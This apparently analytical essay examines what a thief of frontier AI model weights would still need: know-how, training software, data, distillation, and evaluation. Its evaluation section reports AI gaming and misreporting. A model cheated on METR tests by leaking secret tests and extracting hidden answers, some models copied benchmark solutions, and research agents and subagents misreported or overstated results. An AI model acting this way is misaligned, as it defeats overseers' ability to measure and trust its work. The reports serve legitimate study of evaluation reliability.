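If a developer trained its model on internal documents, a thief might be able to get some of their contents by asking the model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee counts this as an exception to his view that weights reveal little beyond the architecture. Another exception is *online learning*, in which a model's weights keep changing as it works. He also thinks that a thief who could take the weights would probably have taken many of the developer's secrets too.

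A commenter on Banerjee's essay doubts that the internal details are in the training data at all, and argues that even if they were, a thief might not be able to extract them by prompting. Leading developers don't publish full lists of their training data, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Training an internal research model on the developer's own code could make it better at working with that code, but every user of the model could then become a source of leaks. Limiting the model to employees would reduce that risk, so an unreleased research model seems more likely to contain such material than a public one.

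The model's recall would be unreliable even if the developer had trained it on internal documents. Language models tend to reproduce text that appeared many times in training much better than text that appeared once. A model might reproduce the name of a common program but not the result of a particular failed experiment. It could also generate a plausible but false answer, and the thief would have no original document to check it against. If the thief asked for 40 of the developer's settings and a quarter of the answers were correct, the thief would have to test all 40 to find the ten good ones, though this might still be quicker than starting from scratch.

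Know-how is more likely to be in the weights as skill. If the developer trained the model on research tasks, the model may have learned to choose good settings or spot a failing run without being able to explain how. Human experts have the same kind of tacit knowledge. A thief would get this skill without having to extract it, although it might be less useful with different tools or data.

After training, an ordinary model's weights stay fixed while it works, so thousands of agents could run experiments at the developer for months without adding anything to the weights file. Their findings would be in notes, logs and the codebase, which stay with the developer. With online learning, the weights would update as the model worked, making a stolen copy considerably more valuable.

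If a stolen model had sped up its developer's research fivefold, most thieves would get a smaller speed-up from it, although Banerjee suggests that a thief could match the developer's. By Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up is possible only if the model can accelerate at least 80% of the work. That share might be lower in the thief's organisation, for example because it lacks the developer's know-how.

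### What lasers and nuclear weapons suggest

The classic evidence that written information can be insufficient comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a sociological study of how scientists learned to build the TEA laser, a type of gas laser. The knowledge spread from Quebec, where scientists first built one, to American and then British laboratories.

Collins later reported that no scientist had built a working copy of the laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact, and no one succeeded when their only contact was a "middle man" who had not built the laser himself.

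In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gave an example of what the written sources left out. Scientists working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram was correct, but it did not show that the length of the wire mattered.

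Such gaps can last for decades. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes measurements of sapphire crystals that Russian scientists had made 20 years earlier. Other scientists repeated them only after years of effort, and Collins again stresses personal contact.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi similarly argue that people could lose the ability to design nuclear weapons if nobody practised it for long enough, even if the documents survived. They interviewed American weapons designers, whose work relied heavily on judgement gained through experience.

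The early history of nuclear weapons fits this view reasonably well. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union did not test its own until August 1949, four years after the first American test. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American project, which took about three years, but it still needed more than five years to get from its January 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test. However, both countries also had to produce the plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect knowledge of the design, so the delays are evidence that they lacked factories as well as know-how.

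AI research differs from these cases in ways that should help a thief. Software can be copied exactly, and much of what a laser builder had to arrange by hand is written out in code. A researcher can also try a new setting in hours without building anything. But the laser builders could see whether their laser worked. A training run with a bad setting may finish normally and produce a slightly worse model, so the researcher doesn't know there is anything to fix.

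### Know-how that is public or moves with staff

Much AI know-how, however, isn't secret. Developers of open-weight models publish technical reports, code and some of their training settings. RAND's report cites DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, although the company reportedly trained them with about a tenth of the computing power. A laboratory can therefore get close to the frontier without its competitors' codebases.

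DeepSeek spent heavily to develop its know-how, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that its widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments, and that analysts estimate it spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. The example shows that a strong laboratory can develop its own know-how, but not that anyone could get it from published papers.

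Know-how also spreads when researchers change employers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Meta recruited researchers from several competitors in 2025. Collins's findings suggest that hiring is a particularly good way to transfer know-how, because someone who has trained a large model can notice problems that no document mentions. An established laboratory probably already employs people with experience at other developers, so stealing a codebase might add little to its general understanding of how to train models, though it could still reveal recent results.

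Even a rich thief can learn only so much by hiring. A researcher who left a year ago doesn't know what the developer discovered last month. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that developers give each employee only the information they need, which would limit what any one of them could take to a new job. A state programme may also struggle to recruit people who have worked at foreign frontier laboratories. If it relied on advisers who had only heard how others trained large models, it might have the same trouble as the scientists who learned about the laser from a middleman.

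Missing know-how probably wouldn't delay an established laboratory's first use of the stolen model by more than a few weeks, most of them spent explaining the laboratory's own systems to the model. For a state programme, the delay could easily be months, unless it already had staff who had trained large models. The model can help with published methods, which it probably learned in training, and can read whatever code the programme has. But it can't supply unpublished results that it never learned, and the programme would have nobody at the developer to ask why a large training run failed.

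## Training software and data pipelines

A thief who steals a finished model doesn't have to repeat the developer's largest training run, but still needs to be able to train models. An automated researcher's experiments are mostly training runs, usually small ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. A stolen model that couldn't start training runs could propose ideas and write code, but couldn't test whether the ideas worked.

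The stolen copy also needs further training to stay useful. Its training data didn't include the thief's code or any research published after its training ended. Notes and instructions help with both gaps, but a developer would normally train a new version.

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. With the usual method, each weight needs about 16 bytes, because the chips also hold the latest correction to the weight and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with a trillion weights would need 16 terabytes, or 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus memory for the data. A method called *low-rank adaptation* uses less memory by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab reported in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that it matched full training in reinforcement learning and on small and medium-sized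 datasets. A thief could probably use it to train the model to use new tools, but not to learn a large body of new knowledge.

### What the training stack does

The training stack first has to divide the work between chips. It can give each group of chips different examples, split single calculations between chips, or put successive parts of the model on successive chips, like an assembly line. An assembly line with *p* stages has idle chips while the first piece of data travels down it and while the last piece leaves. If the software cuts each round of data into *m* pieces, the idle share is

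(*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1).

If a model is split into 8 pipeline stages and each training batch into 8 pieces, the chips are idle 47% of the time, compared with 10% if the batch is split into 64 pieces. Both settings can train the same model, but training takes about 1.7 times as long with 8 pieces, and the thief would see no error message.

Large runs also break down often. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Hardware caused most of them. The stack regularly saves the run's progress to a file called a *checkpoint*, so it can restart from there after a failure. Meta's chips still did useful work more than 90% of the time, and its engineers had to make a significant manual intervention only three times.

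Frequent saving matters more for large runs than for small ones. Suppose that failures happen at random, saving takes a minute and restarting takes no time. At Meta's failure rate, a run on 16,384 chips spends about 90% of its time on useful work if it saves every 20 minutes, but only 59% if it saves every three hours. A run on 1,024 equally reliable chips would fail only about once every two days, so it could save every three hours and still spend 96% of its time on useful work. A thief whose researchers mostly run small experiments can therefore manage with fairly crude recovery software, at least until the thief wants to train a large model from scratch.

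Scheduling many small experiments is a more ordinary problem, since universities and companies have shared computer clusters among competing users for decades. But scheduling software can't determine which of 500 proposed experiments is most worth running.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest part because it combines the serving stack with the training stack. The serving stack runs the model on thousands of tasks, the environments score its attempts, and the training stack changes the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The new weights then go back to the serving stack for another round.

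The serving and training software often calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. If they disagreed by 0.1% on every token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 10,000-token answer would differ by a factor of about 22,000. Real differences partly cancel out, and the software can limit the effect of those that remain. But researchers found in 2025 that this mismatch could destabilize training or even make it collapse. A small serving fault that hardly affects ordinary use could therefore ruin a training run.

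Good public software exists for all of these jobs:

| Job | Public software | What the thief still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing work across chips | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed, TorchTitan | Find efficient settings and add any unfamiliar architecture |
| Saving progress | PyTorch's distributed checkpointing | Provide fast storage and check that restored runs continue correctly |
| Recovering from failures | TorchFT, Nvidia's Resiliency Extension | Learn how its own machines fail and keep spares |
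| Scheduling experiments | Slurm, Kubernetes, Ray | Decide which experiments come first |
| Reinforcement learning | verl, OpenRLHF, slime, prime-rl | Supply the environments and match the two stacks |

Some of this software comes from organisations that train strong models themselves, so the public versions are useful for more than teaching. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, used slime for its GLM-4.5 model, and the American company Prime Intellect used prime-rl for a model described below. The software is best tested on Nvidia's chips and on published architectures, so a thief who had neither Nvidia chips nor a model with a published architecture would have to write more code.

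### How long competent teams took

OpenAI described GPT-3, then the leading language model, in May 2020. *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), by Ben Cottier of the research group Rethink Priorities, examines how quickly others caught up. DeepMind had trained a stronger model, Gopher, about seven months after GPT-3 was described, but didn't announce it for another year. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate attempt to match GPT-3, in May 2022. Cottier found that the main obstacles to catching up were getting enough computing power and people with the right engineering skills.

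Meta also published the logbook that its engineers kept while training OPT-175B. They had calculated that the run would take about 33 days on roughly a thousand chips if nothing went wrong, but it took about two months. Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts, and the team swapped out more than 100 machines. The model's loss shot up several times, and engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint and made the training steps smaller. Meta had money and experienced researchers, so a less experienced team could easily have taken longer.

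These problems have since become more manageable. According to DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, the main training run, on 2,048 chips in 2024, took less than two months, and the team never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because of a jump in the loss. New organisations can also start quickly if they hire experienced people. Elon Musk's company xAI announced its founding in July 2023 and released a test version of its chatbot Grok that November. The company said it had developed the underlying model in four months and written its own training stack. Its founding team included researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google, so its pace is better evidence of how fast experienced people can work than of how fast beginners can.

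All of these teams trained a model from scratch, which a thief doesn't need to do at first. INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect released in November 2025, is a closer parallel. Prime Intellect started from the published weights of GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller Z.AI model with 106 billion weights, and trained the model further with its own reinforcement-learning software. The work took two months on 512 chips, including trial experiments, which suggests that an outside team can improve someone else's model in months rather than years. But Prime Intellect had already built its tools, and Z.AI had published the architecture and a version of the model meant for further training.

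An established laboratory could probably start training the stolen model within a few weeks of getting it to run correctly, because it already has the training software and data pipelines. It could also use the stolen model to run experiments on its own models, which would require no changes to the software or pipelines. A state programme with good engineers and Nvidia chips might need two to four months to get medium-sized training runs working reliably with public software. That estimate is rough and assumes the programme doesn't attempt a frontier-sized run.

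### Training on Huawei chips

A Chinese thief may not have enough Nvidia chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips and had run into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. According to the newspaper, these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned launch in May.

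DeepSeek is one of the best engineering teams in China and knew its own model thoroughly, so this is strong evidence that the move was hard in 2025. But it was possible. Huawei researchers reported in May 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They had designed the model to suit the chips, however, which a thief with somebody else's model can't do.

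By late 2026 the gap had narrowed but not closed. In January, Z.AI announced that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips. The headline of Feng's article is about Huawei chips refining a DeepSeek model, and refining a finished model is the kind of training a thief would want to do first. But Chinese chips were still weak at training in general, and the production code DeepSeek published for Ascend covers only running a model.

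For a Chinese laboratory that already trains models on Huawei's Ascend chips, the chips would add little delay. A laboratory that has only run models on them might need several months, judging by DeepSeek's experience, and there is some risk that a large training run would never work well. That laboratory could limit both the delay and the risk by running the stolen model on Huawei chips and keeping its scarcer Nvidia chips for experiments.

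### Data a thief would have to collect or buy

The first and longest stage of training a model uses text from the web, much of which is public. In 2024 the company Hugging Face released FineWeb, a filtered collection of about 15 trillion tokens, along with the code that produced it. Filtering has a large effect on quality. DataComp-LM, a research project from the same year, trained a model that scored 6.6 percentage points higher on a general knowledge test than the previous best model with open data, while using 40% less computing power. Developers keep their best filters secret, but a thief with a finished model would need them only to train a new model from scratch.

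The later stages of training need data that is harder to find, especially reinforcement-learning environments. An environment for programming might contain a broken program, the tools to run it, and tests that pass only if the model has fixed the fault. One for office work might contain a copy of a company's email and accounting software. Someone has to make sure that the task is possible but not too easy, and that the model can't get a high score by cheating.

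The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that people in the industry mostly quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. At those prices, 10,000 tasks would cost between $2 million and $20 million, which a state or an established laboratory could easily afford. Finding enough skilled people and checking their work would probably take longer than finding the money.

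Some environments are free, and software can generate others. DeepSeek wrote in its V3.2 report in December 2025 that it had generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 difficult prompts for training agents. A competent laboratory could therefore probably build a large collection without the developer's files, but the size of a collection is weak evidence of how well its tasks match frontier research.

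Developers also buy the work of experts, such as doctors who grade a model's diagnoses or lawyers who write model answers. Mercor, a start-up that recruits such experts, is one of the largest suppliers. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Trent Kannegieter, a law student who used to work in the industry, names Surge AI and Turing as similar firms. Kannegieter writes that Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day and cites a report that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion.

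A thief might struggle to use the same suppliers even if it could afford them, because a supplier learns a lot about what its customers are training from the tasks they order, and this could expose the theft. A Chinese state programme would probably have to hire its own experts, and could do so for many subjects.

### Did the Mercor breach expose laboratories' methods?

In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program for connecting software to AI models. The breach matters here because a supplier that works for several developers might hold training data from all of them, along with instructions for making it.

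Mercor has acknowledged the breach, and Meta paused its work with the company. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* adds that OpenAI kept its projects going while it investigated whether its training data had been exposed. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the attack exposed sensitive information about how Mercor's clients train their models and, citing Wired, that the hackers may have taken the "blueprints" for some of the most powerful ones, but neither claim has been confirmed.

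A hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor. The samples it posted included internal Slack messages, ticketing records and videos of contractors working with Mercor's AI systems, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. Mercor did not confirm that the samples were genuine or comment on whether the hackers had reached its clients' datasets. Kannegieter says it is unclear how much of the stolen material was expert-written data or information about clients' methods, and how much was contractors' personal information.

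It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that the breach exposed laboratories' methods. The best evidence is Meta's reaction, since Meta knew what it had given Mercor, but a cautious customer would pause work on suspicion of a leak alone. The breach didn't ruin Mercor. By July the company was in talks at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its earlier one, and had bought Deeptune, an AI-training start-up (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

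The seller allegedly asked for $1 million, less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day, for a copy that could also be sold to others. If the files contained a good share of Mercor's projects, someone with no expert data could have saved months of work. A thief couldn't count on this, though, because they would have to do a lot of sorting through messages, videos and half-finished datasets before they could train on the data.

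### What paid access already provides

The stolen model can itself produce training data. Some companies have trained on the outputs of other developers' models without having the weights, and their experience helps show how useful such data is. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The practice is controversial when a company distils a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

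In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. By Anthropic's count, they had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The laboratories mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming, reasoning and using tools. Some collected answers to train on directly, and Anthropic says others used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude score answers.

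*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter from Anthropic to two senators about a later, larger campaign. In the letter, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had carried out 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 640,000 a day.

In September three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made broader accusations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and claims that they have significantly shortened their development times, but doesn't say by how much.

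Some details in the advisory are doubtful. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of models to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, after the period described. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, so these newer American models could only have contributed to later versions. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. These mistakes don't show that the main accusation is false, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

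The accused companies did not respond to requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic has its own interest in the matter, since it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. The practice is not limited to Chinese companies, since Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

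Distillation is probably closer to the "core" of some of these companies' work than of others'. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude contained 2,000 tokens, they came to 300 million, or about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3's main training run. A small number of good examples can have a disproportionate effect in the later stages of training, but DeepSeek must also have known a great deal about training to make use of them. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have supplied much more of what its model learned.

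Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An organisation with a working pipeline can therefore start collecting data from a better teacher almost immediately. MiniMax's switch was easy because both models used the same service, and collecting the data is only the first step. Still, once an established laboratory has the stolen model running, connecting it to an existing distillation pipeline should take days.

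### What changes when the thief holds the weights

With the weights, the thief no longer needs accounts or a supplier's permission:

| | Paid access | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Limited by accounts, prices and detection | Limited by the thief's chips |
| Reasoning | Often hidden or summarised | Complete |
| Probabilities of other tokens | Few or none | All |
| Reliability of the answers | The developer may alter them | As good as the thief's serving stack |
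| Unreleased models | Unavailable | Available if the thief took one |
| New versions | Available on release | None without another theft |

The first row matters less than it seems. Matching Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would take 57.6 billion tokens, assuming 2,000 tokens of output per exchange. DeepSeek said in 2025 that a server with eight chips running its model produced about 14,800 tokens a second. At a third of that speed, or roughly 5,000 tokens a second each, ten servers would finish in about two weeks. The cost would be small for an established laboratory, but a small group with one server would need more than four months.

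Access to the reasoning is probably more valuable. Leading developers now often show customers only a summary of the steps that a model writes before its answer. Joachim Schaeffer, a researcher, told The Stack in *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?* that it would be a big deal if a laboratory could train on the raw reasoning of frontier models. Anthropic says distillers have tried to get around the restriction by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. What a model writes then may differ from its original reasoning, which a thief running the stolen model can save.

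DeepSeek's paper on R1 (2025) shows how useful a model's full reasoning can be for training another model. DeepSeek used R1 to produce most of a set of about 800,000 examples, then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, on them. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by large-scale reinforcement learning. Training on R1's output was also cheaper.

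The weights also reveal how likely the teacher thought every other token was. Suppose that at some point in an answer the teacher gives "increase" a probability of 60%, "raise" 30% and "reduce" 10%. A customer sees only the word it picked. To estimate the 30% to within five points, the customer would need about 320 answers that all reached the same point. A thief can read off all three numbers at once and train the student to match them, by reducing

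Σ *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)),

where *p* is the teacher's probability for token *x* and *q* is the student's. The sum is zero when the two agree completely. It is simplest to calculate when both models use the same tokenizer, which a thief's own model might not.

Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report (2025) describes having a small model write its own answers and training it to match a larger model's probabilities for each word. This took 1,800 chip-hours, and the small model scored 74.4% on a mathematics test. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point took 17,920 chip-hours and reached 67.6%. The tenfold reduction in chip-hours may not hold for research skills, because these figures come from one company's models and from mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

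A thief with the weights also avoids the defences that developers use against distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists measures that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, such as limiting how deeply the model reasons for suspicious customers, or switching them to a weaker model without telling them. A distiller therefore can't be sure its data is good, and the agencies report that the Chinese companies built systems to check for such changes. A thief running the stolen model only has to check for faults in its own serving setup.

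These advantages are greatest with an unreleased model. If the developer already sells the model, a laboratory that distils it through paid access has much of what the theft would provide, and may also use the model for its daily work. MiniMax used Claude Code for its internal programming, according to the advisory. Stealing the weights of a model on sale might speed up such a laboratory's research only slightly.

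### What generated data can't replace

Distillation can improve a student model's reasoning, as the results for R1 showed in 2025. It can't fill every gap in the student's knowledge, because a few hundred thousand examples can't contain everything a large teacher knows. Critics used to argue more broadly that students learn to sound like their teachers without becoming as capable. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) supported that view. People rated the answers of its imitation models highly, but the models did little better on tests of knowledge and skill that the training examples didn't cover.

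Generated data also can't take the student far beyond the teacher. If the stolen model gets a rule of contract law wrong, the answers it generates will repeat the mistake, and a lawyer would have to find it. Human experts are therefore most useful on the questions where the model is unreliable. Training the stolen model on its own unfiltered answers gives it no new information. It can improve from its own answers only if something outside it, such as a test or a person, picks out the good ones.

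Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of models trains only on the previous one's output, unusual content vanishes and quality eventually collapses. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that keeping the original human data in the mix prevented the collapse. A thief has good reason to keep human data, and FineWeb and similar collections are free, so collapse is not a serious obstacle unless the thief trains only on model output.

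The largest gap is in research. The model can describe a thousand experiments, but the thief has to run them to learn the results, and the number of chips limits how many can be run. The model can also write a new training environment in minutes, including the program that scores each attempt. If that program rewards the wrong behavior, the next model will become very good at that behavior, and its rising scores will look like progress.

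## Testing and reviewing what the model produces

A thief has to check whether the stolen model works as well as it did for its developer, and whether its research results are correct. A fault in how the model is served can be hard to spot, and so can a mistaken research result, because it may come with tidy code and a convincing report.

### Checking the copy without reference scores

A thief could check the copy by running a test and comparing the result with the developer's score on it, the *reference score*. Developers usually publish some of these scores when they release a model, often in a system card such as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). An unreleased model has no public system card, and stealing the model doesn't give the thief the developer's private tests or the model's scores on them.

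A score is also hard to interpret without knowing how the developer obtained it. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, shortly before its launch. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex scaffolding and shared other benchmark scores, neither of which a thief would have.

The thief could instead compare the stolen model with an older one from the same developer, since the new one should be better. This would reveal a large fault but could easily miss a moderate one. If the new model should score 8 points higher than the old one but a fault lowers its score by 5, it still scores 3 points higher, and the thief has no reason to look for a fault.

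A laboratory that wants to speed up its research can manage without reference scores, because it can give the stolen model and its own model the same research tasks and use whichever does better. But it won't know how much of the stolen model's ability it is losing, at least until the developer releases the model and publishes its scores. By then, competitors can pay to use it too.

### One model, three scores

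METR's main measure of a model is its *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long it would take a person. It isn't how long the model can keep running.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

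| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, based partly on the scores OpenAI had shared. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A thief who didn't notice the cheating might conclude that the model was many times better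 than either.

Cheating also makes it harder to check whether a stolen copy is working properly. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the same weights could score differently in the thief's scaffold than in the developer's, even if the thief runs them perfectly. The model's saved reasoning may show what it was trying to do, but someone has to read it or write a program to do so.

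### Tests with wrong answers

A test can also give misleading results when the model is honest. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the programming benchmark that also has a private set from start-ups. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. OpenAI based its 30% estimate on these counts.

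Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that weren't in the instructions. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions. Some instructions left out requirements or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour.

The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks and failed about 144. The auditors judged at least 200 tasks broken, so these models must each have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, but others may have come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

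The exact share of broken tasks is uncertain. The engineers checked only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could have missed faults in the other 445. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, describes a separate audit of the whole set in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. OpenAI's figure also counts tasks whose tests are too lenient, which may explain much of the difference.

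Finding such faults takes time even for a leading developer. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February after finding serious problems with the previous standard test (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026), but withdrew the recommendation in July. A thief relying on public tests would benefit from audits like these, but usually only after months of using the faulty test.

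Broken tasks do less harm when the thief only compares a copy's score with a reference score, because they affect both scores in the same way. They matter more when the thief uses the scores to decide what the model can do without supervision, or trains the next model on similar tasks.

A high benchmark score can be weak evidence of a model's ability. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. In their own benchmark, an agent collects trade records from an unreliable database. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script that used no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold did the difficult work, such as retrying failed requests and removing duplicates. The grading program checked only the form of the answer, so invented records got the same score as correct ones.

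The researchers corrected two faults in the benchmark by giving the difficult decisions to the models and grading the records against the truth. Scores then ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open-weight models. Correcting only one fault would not have been enough. Most benchmarks are probably much better than this one was, but a thief writing new tests in a hurry could make both mistakes.

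### Choosing between models

An established laboratory that compares the stolen model with its own also has to choose a scaffold, and that choice can change which model looks best. On one of the benchmarks Zhang and colleagues audited, switching between four scaffolds moved a model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the ranking of the models.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* measured this problem on nine benchmarks, using almost 30,000 attempts by 54 models. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and a ranking with a reliability of 1 would stay the same if someone repeated the evaluation under new conditions. Rankings of particular combinations of model and scaffold had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of models averaged over scaffolds had a reliability of only 0.148 to 0.841.

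Adding tasks of the same kind barely improves the reliability of a model ranking, because it doesn't remove the effect of the scaffold. An unlimited number of them would raise reliability by at most about 0.1. Spreading the same number of tasks across all nine benchmarks raised reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had been run with only two scaffolds.

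A laboratory committed to one scaffold can find out fairly reliably which model works better in it. But it probably tuned that scaffold for its own model, so if it tests no others, it could reject a stolen model that would have performed better than its own in a different scaffold. Trying two or three scaffolds on a varied set of tasks would reduce this risk.

### Good engineering, rejected papers

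None of these tests shows whether a model can do research that has no known answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. They gave an agent each paper's central question, and each paper's authors later graded the agent's answer.

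The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit for renting chips. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix a bug in the scaffold and extend the deadline, but the agents did all the research engineering themselves.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had first tried, but abandoned the more ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents reported negative results that their evidence was too weak to support, and left more than half of their model budget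 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented experiments to make their papers look better. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. An expert reading the final papers therefore had to find the failures by recognising weak reasoning, which is harder to automate than checking the numbers against the logs.

AI reviewers were of limited help. In about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it noticed many of the problems the human experts later raised. But it listed serious problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. It also usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts clearly rejected. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

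The experiment can't show how well the AI reviewers would recognise good work. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

A state programme with few experienced researchers could have trouble at this point. It would receive polished reports of real experiments but have nobody who could tell which conclusions to believe. If the managers asked several AI reviewers and got different verdicts, they might trust the most encouraging one, as the agents did. The authors who graded these papers had spent months on the same questions, and few thieves would have someone that well qualified for every project.

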